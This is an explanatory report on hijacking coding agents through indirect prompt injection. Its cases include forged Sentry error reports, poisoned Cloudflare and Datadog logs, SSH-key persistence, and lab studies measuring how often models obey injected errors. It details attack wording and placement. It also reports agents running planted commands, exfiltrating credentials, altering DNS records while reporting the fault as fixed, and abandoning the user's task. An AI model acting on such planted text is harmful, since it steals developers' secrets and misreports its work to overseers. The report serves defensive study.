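# Theft of Developer Keys and Lasting Access through Hijacked Coding Agents

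## How coding agents come to hold keys and read strangers' text

A coding agent is a language model that reads code and other text, runs commands and edits files to complete software tasks. Developers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to fix bugs, write features and review proposed changes. An agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it, so it can reach that person's keys (passwords, access tokens and other secrets that open cloud accounts, code repositories and servers). It also reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including error reports, issue comments and web pages.

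An attacker who can write some of the text a model reads while working for someone else can plant instructions in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the instructions make an agent take actions its user did not ask for, the attack is also agent hijacking. A hijacked agent may send the developer's keys to the attacker (exfiltration) or set up lasting access for the attacker.

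### One debugging request

Suppose a developer's website has started to crash for some visitors. The site reports each crash to Sentry, an error tracker, or service that collects failures from running programs. The developer asks a coding agent to look up the crash and fix it. This is an everyday request, and Sentry's documentation suggests a similar one that asks the agent to diagnose a numbered issue and propose solutions.

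The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that loads its instructions, runs its tools and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force, any instructions the user has saved and, at the end, the developer's request. The model receives all this as tokens, numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and generates a reply. The reply is sometimes a final answer, but in coding work it is more often a tool call, which asks the harness to do something such as run a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

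Here, an early tool call is a query to Sentry, which the agent sends over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for querying outside services and receiving their answers as text. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent's application a host. The host runs clients that talk to servers, and Sentry operates one of those servers. The developer connects the agent to it once, by logging in to Sentry and approving access. Companies that run their own copy of Sentry instead give the agent a token, which, according to Sentry's documentation, should have read and write access to projects, teams and events.

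The agent receives a description of the fault. Redpanda's manual for its connection to Sentry, *Sentry Managed MCP Server*, lists issues, the events behind them with their stack traces (the function calls in progress when the program failed) and the code changes most likely to have caused them. In the manual's intended use, the agent diagnoses the bug from this material and then fixes the code. So the harness appends the report to the prompt, and the model uses it to choose its next tool calls. It opens the file that the stack trace points to, runs a command to reproduce the fault, perhaps installs a package, edits the code and runs the tests.

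The commands therefore depend on text from Sentry, and that text depends partly on whoever caused the error, because an error message often repeats what a visitor typed. An attacker can also send Sentry a forged report of a crash, as the firm Tenet Security did in the tests described in SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*.

The harness resends the conversation's history with every call to the model, so planted text stays in the model's context until the session ends or the harness replaces the history with a summary. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Bolin pointed out that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

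### Why instructions and data arrive as the same text

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models can't receive instructions and other text separately in this way. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens", whether it came from the user or from a web page the user wanted summarised.

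Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker takes control of a model by placing instructions in material it is likely to retrieve. That material could be a web page, an email, or code that a programmer imports from a public repository. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and they compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. In 2023 this was partly an analogy, because most of the systems they attacked could do little beyond search and talk. It is nearly literal for a coding agent with a command line, because instructions in the text it reads can lead it to run commands.

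Model developers try to mark where text comes from by wrapping each piece in tags that give it a role, such as system, user or tool output. They train the model to grant some roles more authority than others, and it is supposed to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the roles a model assigns internally don't reliably match these tags. They trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which role it was assigning to each token. In a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text, even though the entire conversation was inside user tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where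 this role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Not every planted sentence works. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, an agent with a command line and a local file of secrets had to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload the file. The plain instruction succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to 56–70%. The researchers concluded that current models resist familiar attacks mostly because they learned the pattern in training, which helps little against unfamiliar attacks.

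### The keys within reach

Most of the keys on a developer's machine are bearer keys. The standard for bearer tokens, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. A copy works as well as the original, and the service cannot tell a thief from the owner by the token alone.

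The best count of the secrets on such machines comes from data stolen in November 2025, when a wave of malicious software packages called Shai-Hulud 2 took credentials from the computers that installed them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the security company GitGuardian, analysed the stolen data and counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. Each live secret sat in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, the command history and the code editor's configuration, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). An agent that searches a project folder or reads a configuration file can come across keys without looking for them. GitGuardian also found that 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets and 5% held more than 100. Those counts must include repeats, because they add up to far more than 33,185. The machines are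 also not a random sample, since all had installed a malicious package and 59% were build servers rather than personal computers.

Keys collect in the files that connect agents to outside services. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, including 2,117 confirmed as working. It noted that popular setup guides tell developers to paste keys straight into those files.

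The damage a stolen key can do depends on what it gives access to and how long it works. The cloud provider AWS documents both for its keys. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* does so for repository tokens, and its page on GITHUB_TOKEN does so for the token that build servers receive. npm's *About access tokens* covers the tokens used to publish JavaScript packages.

| Key | What it opens | How long it lasts |
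|---|---|---|
| Long-term cloud access key (AWS) | Whatever its owner may do in the cloud account | No expiry |
| Temporary cloud credentials (AWS) | Whatever the assigned role may do | A few minutes to several hours |
| Personal access token (GitHub) | The owner's repositories, within the permissions chosen for the token | 30 days by default for the newer, fine-grained kind; the owner may choose no expiry |
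| Build-server token (GITHUB_TOKEN) | The one repository that the job belongs to | Until the job ends: at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 on a company's own |
| Publishing token (npm) | New versions of the packages it covers | 7 days by default, 90 at most |
| SSH private key | Every server or account that lists its public half | No expiry in the ordinary form |
| The agent's own login | The model provider's service, on the developer's account | Depends on the provider and the type of login |

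npm publishing tokens could last indefinitely until October 2025, when GitHub, which owns npm, announced the caps in *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Two months later, GitHub cancelled all the older unlimited tokens and replaced the ordinary command-line login with a two-hour session (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Automated publishing still relies on tokens that skip the second login factor. These can publish a new version directly until January 2027, when npm plans to require a maintainer's approval.

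When nobody sets an expiration date, a stolen key can keep working for years. GitHub automatically revokes a token if someone pushes it to a public repository or leaves it unused for a year, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, but a thief who keeps the token private and uses it occasionally triggers neither rule. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked.

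Many projects now run coding agents unsupervised on build servers, the machines that automatically test, review and publish code. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found roughly 30,300 workflow files (the scripts that tell a build server what to do) referring to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Such an agent holds the repository's GITHUB_TOKEN, can run commands and can post comments that outsiders see. In the fully automated set-ups studied in the paper, it starts work when an outsider proposes a change. The token expires when the job ends, but projects often store cloud keys and publishing tokens on the same servers, and those last longer.

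### SSH key pairs and persistence

SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer, uses a pair of linked keys instead of a bearer key. The developer generates the pair, keeps the private key and puts the public key in the authorised-keys file of each server. At login, the developer's computer signs a fresh piece of data with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper gets nothing they can reuse. But it normally sits in a file on the developer's disk, and anyone who copies that file can produce the same signatures unless a passphrase protects the key.

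An attacker who controls an agent can exploit this arrangement in two ways. The first is to steal the private key, which means getting a secret off the machine and opens every server that accepts the key. The developer can end that access by generating a new pair and removing the old public key from each server. The second is to have the agent add the attacker's own public key to the authorised-keys file. No secret leaves the machine, and the attacker can still log in after the developer replaces their own keys, until somebody finds the extra line and deletes it. However, the planted key opens only the account whose file the agent changed, and only if that computer accepts SSH connections and the attacker can reach it. Rented cloud servers commonly meet both conditions, but many laptops do not.

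Persistence is access that survives the end of the hijacked session. A stolen key provides it for as long as the key works, so a long-term AWS key is far more useful to a thief than a two-hour npm session. Some keys can also create further access. Before July 2026, an attacker with a leaked npm token that bypassed two-factor authentication could issue new tokens or add a maintainer to a package. GitHub then closed that route (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). GitHub users can still give a personal token permission to change the SSH keys registered to their account. Greshake and colleagues had already described persistence that needs no key, in which injected text copies itself into a model's stored memory and returns in later sessions.

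### Willison's three conditions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The debugging request involves all three. The private data are the source code and the keys on the developer's machine. The error report is untrusted content, since a stranger may have written part of it. The agent can send data out through the command line, because almost any command that contacts a web address can carry a stolen key. A build server also meets the three conditions, as Isbarov and colleagues observed, and there the agent can send data out in a public comment.

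A combination of tools can expose private data even when no single tool is at fault. Willison objects that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, so that one supplies the private data and another the stranger's text. Vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the route the attacker used to send data out, but they cannot do this for a combination the user has put together. A single tool can also create the same risk. An MCP server for GitHub could read public issues, open private repositories and publish their contents in a proposed change.

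Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that combines the three conditions. Plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time in Ye and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that how easy this is depends on the model and the attacker's skill. The conditions make theft possible, and the model's behaviour determines how often it happens. A developer who reads each command before it runs might stop some attempts, but fewer developers now get the chance. Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which Claude Code runs many commands without asking, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

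The trifecta tests for data theft, so it does not cover the planted SSH key. An agent can add a line to the authorised-keys file without reading anything private or sending anything out. The attack requires only that the agent reads untrusted content and has permission to write to that file.

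## A field test of forged error reports

In June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, sent forged error reports to real organisations' Sentry projects to see whether coding agents would run a command planted in them. It called the attack agentjacking. Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations open to forged reports, and more than 100 agents acted on the reports in "controlled testing", according to its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026).

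The researchers, Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, work for Tenet Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack. Its product simulates what an agent is likely to do next and blocks steps that look risky. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) covered the company's commercial launch, with $6 million in seed funding, on 17 June, eight days after the date on the study. Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives that same day as the end of the testing period. All the figures come from Tenet, and journalists reported them without repeating the tests.

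Beyond the Sentry study, an undated Tenet Security sales sheet also uses "agentjacking" for instructions planted in emails and customer records.

### Why an error tracker accepts reports from strangers

A web page usually crashes in the visitor's browser, on a computer that the site's owner doesn't control. The browser has to send an error report to Sentry, which has to know which project the report belongs to. Each project therefore has a Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that identifies the project and lets anyone who has it submit events. The site's owner puts the DSN in the JavaScript that every visitor downloads. A password wouldn't restrict who can submit events, because it would have to be in the same public code.

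Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Sentry's documentation describes the DSN as safe to publish because it only permits writing. Someone who copies it can't read the project's existing reports but can fill in almost every part of a new one. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* lists the error message, the stack trace, the tags, the user's details and the trail of events leading up to the crash among the fields they can set. Sentry processes the forged event like any genuine crash.

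This arrangement did little harm while only people read the reports. A fake report may waste a developer's afternoon, but an agent with command-line access may run a command that the report contains.

### From a forged event to running code

Tenet made its forged event look like advice from Sentry. It wrote the planted text in Markdown, a notation for headings, tables and code blocks, and put it in the error message and some context field names. When Sentry's MCP server returned the event, the text had the same layout as Sentry's own template, according to The Hacker News. A section headed "resolution" presented a command as a diagnostic step.

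The forged event sits among the project's open issues and has no effect until a developer asks the agent for help. A general request to fix the unresolved issues is enough, even if the developer hasn't noticed the forged one. The agent then retrieves the forged event over MCP along with the genuine ones and treats the planted text as guidance. Sentry's server only supplies the text, and the agent runs the command with its own command-line tool.

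In Tenet's test, the command downloaded a package from the public npm registry and ran it with the developer's permissions. Agents routinely install packages while debugging, so this step is hard to distinguish from normal work. Tenet claims that security tools have nothing to flag because every action in the chain was authorised.

Tenet says such a program could reach keys including AWS keys, GitHub tokens and Sentry tokens stored in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to each program), along with credentials for git, the tool that tracks changes to code. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) adds Kubernetes credentials, which are used to control clusters of servers, and SSH agent sockets. An SSH agent socket connects to the program that keeps a developer's SSH keys unlocked, so an intruder who can use it can log in to other servers without copying the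 private key.

The attacker also doesn't have to tailor the report to each target. Muncaster notes that once the text works, an attacker could send it to thousands of projects at once.

### What the test package collected

Tenet wrote the package itself. According to HEAL Security, which gives the most detailed account, the package looked at environment variables, checked the sizes of the configuration files for AWS and Docker (a tool for running software in isolated containers), and inspected network connections. It then sent what HEAL Security calls "exposure metadata" to a server that Tenet controlled. The blog essay *Agentjacking: A Fake Error Report Has an 85% Chance of Hijacking Your Claude Code* likewise says the package reported that credential files existed.

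Tenet's package most likely confirmed that keys were present without taking them, although some of the coverage reads as though it took them. Tenet's own summary uses the phrase "silently exfiltrated", but to describe what an attacker could do with the method. Hackread is more careful, saying that the attack would expose developers' secrets if someone used it with a malicious package. It is less clear what Tenet's package recorded from the environment variables, which often contain the keys themselves, because HEAL Security doesn't specify whether the package recorded only the variables' names.

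Checking that the file existed was enough for the test, because a program running as the developer can normally open the developer's files. Where Tenet's code ran and found the file, a thief's code could have read it.

It is unclear whether the organisations had agreed to take part. Tenet's summary and most of the coverage describe the tests only as controlled, which refers to how Tenet limited the package, not to permission. Other details suggest that at least some organisations had no warning. Tenet collected the DSNs by inspecting public websites and searching code and internet-scan indexes. It also labelled the package's messages as a responsible-disclosure security scan, which is most useful to an administrator who wasn't expecting the traffic. Tenet may still have had agreements with some of the organisations.

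### Reading the figures

The 2,388 organisations are those for which Tenet found a valid DSN. Only 71 of them, about 3%, appear among the top million sites in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Since a website that reports its crashes to Sentry normally carries a DSN in its code, the total probably reflects how widely Tenet searched more than how many organisations are at risk. A forged report can harm an organisation only if someone there uses an agent that queries Sentry and can run commands, and Tenet did not establish this for most of the 2,388.

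The second figure, "more than 100", counts agents in Tenet's summary and organisations in Hackread's report, while HEAL Security reports more than 100 confirmed cases of an agent running the package. These counts would differ if one organisation had several agents. The organisations included a technology company worth about $250 billion, a large hosting provider, scientific software firms, individual developers and, according to Hyrax, a cloud-security vendor. If Tenet had sent a forged report to all 2,388 organisations, 100 would be about 4%. But its summary doesn't give the number that received one, and some organisations may have been unaffected only because nobody there asked an agent about Sentry during those weeks.

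Tenet's best-known number is an 85% success rate. Muncaster and The Hacker News apply it to leading coding agents in general, and Muncaster names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Success appears to mean that the agent ran the planted command, not that anyone lost a key. The coverage gives no count of attempts and no separate rates for the three agents.

The Hacker News presents the 85% as the result of the tests on the 100 or so organisations, but it isn't obvious how Tenet could have measured a rate there. Tenet would learn of a success when its package sent a message back, but would receive nothing if an agent read the report and ignored it, or never opened it. A success rate requires counting failures too, so the 85% probably comes from set-ups where Tenet could watch every attempt, such as its own machines. In that case, it estimates how often an agent follows the report's instructions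 after reading it, and the field cases show that agents in ordinary use sometimes do. Multiplying 85% by 2,388 would not give a meaningful number of victims.

The package's message would also look the same whether the harness ran the command automatically or only after a developer clicked "approve". The figures therefore don't separate failures by the model from failures by the person supervising it.

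According to Hyrax, Tenet's tests covered Windows, macOS, containers, build pipelines and cloud machines. Hyrax also describes one case in which a sandboxed Codex agent ran the package on a build server. The planted text had reached the agent in data it was supposed to read. If Tenet learned of that case from the message the package sent, the sandbox must have allowed traffic out to Tenet's server, which a stricter sandbox would have blocked.

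Some outlets misreported the tests. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* described an "active exploit campaign", as if criminals had carried out the attacks. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported that a single forged report had taken over all the coding agents at the $250 billion company. Hackread reported only that AI assistants there ran the test code. The CPO Magazine article also said it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

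### Warnings in the prompt

Tenet also tried telling the agents to ignore untrusted data, using detailed system prompts and skills (instruction files that an agent loads for particular kinds of task). The agents still ran the planted command, according to Forkast, which concludes that a better prompt can't fix the problem.

Sternberg offered an explanation in an interview with TechSpective (2026). When an agent finds what looks like a real fault, it reasons towards a fix, and by the time it reaches the planted command, it treats the command as the result of its own investigation. It therefore doesn't apply warnings about outside data to the command. This fits loosely with the experiments of Ye and colleagues, in which forged reasoning in the model's own style worked far better than a plain instruction, although Tenet's text imitated Sentry's advice rather than the model's reasoning.

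The coverage doesn't give success rates with and without the warning, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. If a warning had cut the rate from 95% to 50%, agents would still have run the command "anyway" in half the attempts, but the warning would have been worth having. CPO Magazine went further and wrote that agents would always obey the planted text, which is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 85%. Laboratory tests of injected errors, with counted attempts, have also produced results that differ from Tenet's. Tenet's result does rule out relying on a warning as the only protection.

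### Sentry's reply and the dispute over who should fix the flaw

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day, according to Hyrax, but declined to change the underlying design and called the issue "technically not defensible". It did turn on a service-wide filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test, but an attacker who words the report differently would get past it. The blog essay on the 85% figure points out that these details of Sentry's response come from Tenet alone.

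Sentry has a reasonable argument that it can't easily screen incoming reports. It can't require senders to prove themselves with a secret, because the code that sends the reports is public and anyone could read the secret there. It also can't easily judge reports by their content, since a genuine error message may contain code, commands or anything a visitor typed. HEAL Security reports that Sentry pointed instead to middleware on the model's side, meaning software that checks what passes between a model and its tools. Sternberg partly agrees, telling TechSpective that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session once the data has left its servers, but he didn't think this excused Sentry from responsibility.

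The argument applies less to how Sentry sends reports out. Sentry runs the MCP server that passes events to agents, and Tenet's text gained credibility by copying that server's layout. Without rejecting a single report, Sentry could strip the formatting from any field that an outsider can fill in, or mark those fields as unverified. Neither step would stop an agent from obeying an instruction written as a plain sentence, and Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably respect labels showing where text came from, which gives reason to doubt the second. But the steps would make the forgery less convincing with little inconvenience to genuine users.

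Tenet traces the problem to the models, which it says can't distinguish the data they read from instructions to act. That would seem to make developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI responsible for fixing it, but the blog essay quotes OpenAI conceding in late 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Sternberg adds that a request to install a new package may be legitimate at one company and malicious at another, and that a model developer doesn't know enough about a customer's business to tell which.

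Harness makers are better placed than either, because the harness turns the model's request into a running command. It can ask for approval or refuse a network connection regardless of what the model concluded from the report, and the same check works for text from any service. Tenet similarly concludes that the only place left to stop the attack is the moment the agent acts. Its own product works at that point, so the company had a reason to dismiss the alternatives. But it also released Agent-JackStop, a free set of protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code that applies part of the same idea.

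The Next Web's *Agentjacking* summed up the dispute as nobody wanting to take responsibility for the fix. Sternberg compares it to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who had to secure what. He recommends that customers start by listing where their agents run, what data they handle and how much of it comes from outside the company. Customers can do this without relying on any vendor, but many of them will have connected Sentry to an agent by following the vendors' own instructions.

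### The same attack through other services

In August 2026, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. It extended the attack to Cloudflare, which filters and carries web traffic, and Datadog, which monitors running software. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that Tenet had notified both companies and Sentry in June.

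In the Cloudflare version, the attacker puts instructions inside a web request that the firewall is certain to block, because the firewall logs blocked requests word for word. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the planted text and changes the company's DNS records to point to the attacker. These records tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company's domain. The agent then reports the problem as solved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the set-up that Cloudflare recommends. The attacker gains control of the company's web and email traffic, which can include password-reset messages, without first stealing a key.

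Datadog is closer to the Sentry case. It has a key meant for the public part of a website, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys exposed online. An attacker can use one to plant a false alert, which an agent reads when an engineer asks it to check for errors. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that in Tenet's demonstration, Claude Code ran the command planted in the alert and sent out cloud credentials and secrets from its environment. By contrast, the package in the June field test appears only to have checked that keys were present.

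The new attack on Sentry went through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for diagnosing faults. Seer read the forged report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the remedy. This weakens the defence of having one model check material before another acts on it, because the first model can remove the signs that a stranger wrote the text.

Tenet also had one AI agent write the attack for another. Each time the target refused, the attacking agent used the refusal to work out wording the target would accept, until the attack succeeded. Tenet ran this as a laboratory test with two separate sessions and no shared memory. If the method works generally, an agent that refuses a first attempt may still comply with a later one, particularly if the attacker can practise on a copy of the same product.

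Coker's article opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to Ghostjacking. This claim is based on figures showing that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it also lets an agent read the firewall's logs and change its DNS records, and neither percentage measures how many companies do.

The general pattern is easier to accept than the percentages, because it depends on a design that many services share. Forkast cites reporting by VentureBeat that the incident-alert service PagerDuty and the issue tracker Jira have the same weakness, and The Next Web adds support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation. Hyrax advises companies to check whether each service their agents query accepts text from the public internet without a login. Sentry and Datadog would clearly fail that check, but a reviewer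 might pass Cloudflare's log, because few people would expect that a stranger can write to a list of blocked requests.

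## Laboratory tests of whether models obey injected errors

Researchers in a laboratory can count failed attempts as well as successful ones, which Tenet couldn't do in the field. The success rates they found range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, its harness and the wording of the planted text.

### The same attack in an error message and an ordinary reply

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to follow a planted instruction when it arrives in an error message. An agent has to recover from errors to finish its work, so they expected it to treat an error message as guidance on what to do next. They call this "implicit authority".

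Each model played a developer's assistant with five tools, which could search the code, read files, send email, post data to a web address and log in to services. The attacker controlled only what the search tool returned, and planted instructions there to email a list of the project's files to an outside address. The system prompt did not warn about such text and instructed the model to use its judgement when a tool failed. The attack succeeded if the model called the email tool with the attacker's address. When a model replied without calling a tool, a second model judged whether the reply complied with the planted instructions.

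The researchers put the planted request in three ordinary, successful replies and then in an error message about an expired login. A program then varied the error message one feature at a time, including the type of error, phrasing, signs of official authority, urgency and position of the instruction. The three most successful variants of each round became the starting point for the next.

| Model | Ordinary replies (3 texts) | First error message (1 text) | All error variants |
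|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% (11 of 40) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% (9 of 39) |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% (26 of 39) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% (26 of 40) |
| Mean | 16.7% | 50% | 46% |

Patel and Pai's main claim is that the error message tripled mean compliance, from 16.7% to 50%, but both means come from very few texts. The 16.7% comes from Qwen3-Coder alone, which followed two of the three ordinary replies but ignored the error message, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The 50% comes from two of the four models following a single error message. If Gemini had refused that message, the mean would have been 25%.

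The requests also differed in content. Patel and Pai describe the instructions as identical, but in their appendix, the example of an ordinary reply asks the model to send its search results away for indexing, while the error message asks for the file list as a step to complete before retrying the search. The error message gives the model a reason to comply, since the model appears to be stuck until it does. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of an error message from the effect of a better pretext.

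The paper also reports compliance of "up to 100%". This refers to the best of about 40 variants for each model, not to an average. It suggests that an attacker who can test many variants on a model will probably find one that works, but it doesn't show how often a typical malicious error message succeeds. GPT-5.5, for example, ignored 30 of its 39 variants. Even the rates across all variants probably overstate how often a typical message succeeds, because later rounds built on the variants that had done best.

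Placing the instruction in the middle of the message, between the explanation of the error and a harmless closing sentence, worked on all four models. Moderate urgency worked only on GLM-5.1, and official-looking reference numbers worked only on GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, the two models that already complied most often. A filter for pressure or claims of authority could therefore miss the most effective version of the message.

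A smaller experiment in the paper better isolates the effect of the error format. The researchers took five texts that had already worked on at least one model and presented each as a structured error and as plain text, keeping everything else the same. They ran 15 pairs on GLM-5.1 and 15 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and read the models' reasoning. GLM-5.1 treated the request as a required procedure in 53% of the error runs and in none of the plain-text runs. When Gemini refused, its reasoning mentioned a possible injection or data theft, and when it complied with an error, its reasoning didn't mention safety. This is better evidence for implicit authority than the tripled average, although choosing texts that had already succeeded as errors biases the comparison toward the error format. Patel and Pai call the idea of a separate "corrective reasoning mode" speculative.

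A model can also flag an instruction as suspicious and still follow it. GPT-5.5 flagged the injected instruction in 44% of the cases where it complied, while GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged it. Across the four models, agents that complied dropped the user's task about 80% of the time, so a developer might notice only that the search never happened.

### Why models misjudge where text comes from

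The role-confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues offer a broader explanation that doesn't depend on errors. The researchers trained classifiers on passages of web text, wrapping each passage in all five role tags in turn so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then removed every tag from a normal conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The style of the reasoning passages was enough for the classifiers to identify them as reasoning with an average probability of 83%, almost the same as with the correct tags.

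They also wrapped messages from real users in tags for tool output, which is how a command in an error report reaches an agent. In four models, these messages registered as user text with an average probability of 76–88% and as tool output with at most 20%.

Another test separated the style of forged reasoning from its argument. The researchers attached forged reasoning to harmful chat requests, then removed the model's characteristic phrasing while keeping the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). This suggests that the models complied because they treated the text as their own conclusions, not because the argument was persuasive.

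An attacker can sometimes make a command register as user text by stating that it came from the user, without imitating a style. For the agent experiment, the researchers put one fixed upload command into 212 templates, some of which included such a statement. Those templates were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the command registered as user text. This is a problem for any defence that labels untrusted text in words, because an attacker can write a competing label.

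Ye and colleagues didn't test error messages, so their work supports the VATS hypothesis only indirectly. An error message is real tool output and doesn't need to be disguised. The model might misidentify the instruction inside it as the user's, or identify it as tool output and follow it anyway because it seems necessary for the task. Running the classifiers on the VATS messages would help distinguish between these explanations. So far, the classifiers have been run only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, although the forged-reasoning attack also worked on the larger GPT-5.

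### Zero in two products against 85% in Tenet's test

Patel and Pai also tried their texts on two coding agents, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex running GPT-5.5. Neither agent followed any of the instructions, and both described them as attempts to steal data. Without these products' harnesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro had complied with 28% of the error variants and GPT-5.5 with 23%.

The researchers attribute this result to the harness. Both products were working under instruction files stored in the code repository, and both flag sensitive commands for the user's approval. They could also search the code themselves, so when the attacker's search tool reported an error, the agent could run an ordinary text search instead of fixing the fault. The researchers think an agent without that alternative might have complied. But they didn't remove these protections one at a time, so the cause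 of the zero compliance rate is uncertain. They also don't report how many trials they ran, and they left out GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, the models that complied most often.

Tenet's 85% applies to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, so Codex is the only product in both tests. The gap is most likely due to the planted text. Tenet's text looked like Sentry's own advice on a fault the developer had asked the agent to fix, and its command installed a package, which is normal in debugging. The VATS text was an instruction to email a list of files to a stranger, which has little to do with the agent's task of searching code and looks like data theft.

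*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording can matter. The researchers planted 20 data-collection tasks in an instruction file for the code editor Cursor and changed only the text around them. Cursor carried out 15 of the 20 with the original framing and 19 when the researchers moved the text to another position. When they removed the heading that made the task a compulsory first step and left only a debugging excuse, it carried out none. The product and its permissions stayed the same, so wording alone can produce a gap as large as the one between Tenet's result and zero. Changing the developer's request made much less difference, and Cursor still carried out 15 to 19 of the 20 tasks.

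How each team chose its text may also matter. Tenet had probably refined its report before measuring how well it worked. If so, its 85% is more comparable to the 100% for the best variant in VATS than to the VATS averages of 23–67%.

Other differences are harder to weigh:

- **Permissions.** The 85% may include commands that a developer approved by mistake. Approval prompts can't fully explain the zero, though, because both products also recognised the attack.
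- **Versions.** GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and a Codex agent running an older model might have been easier to hijack.
- **Definition of success.** Tenet counted an agent that ran a package, while VATS counted one that emailed a file list. An agent might do the first and refuse the second. Neither outcome means that a developer lost a key.

The two results are compatible if coding agents can reject a crude request in an error message and still follow a well-disguised one. To test this directly, researchers could give both texts to the same version of Codex with the same permissions.

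### High success rates in code editors

The experiment on wording was a small part of the study by Liu and colleagues. In the main tests, they planted 314 tasks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put each task in a rules file, a set of project guidelines that developers often download from the internet, then asked the editor to improve some code.

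Cursor carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the planted tasks, depending on the project. In a comparison of editors and models on one project, the rate was highest for Cursor with automatic model selection (83.4%) and lowest for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro (41.1%). The editor seems to have made a difference here too, since Claude 4 Sonnet complied in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

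Tasks that sought credentials succeeded in 133 of 195 tests in Cursor, or 68.2%. These tasks included searching files and command histories for passwords and private keys, as well as guessing passwords and recording keystrokes. Tasks that sent data out succeeded in 25 of 45 tests, or 55.6%. The two kinds of task were tested separately, so the study doesn't give a rate for finding a key and then sending it to an attacker.

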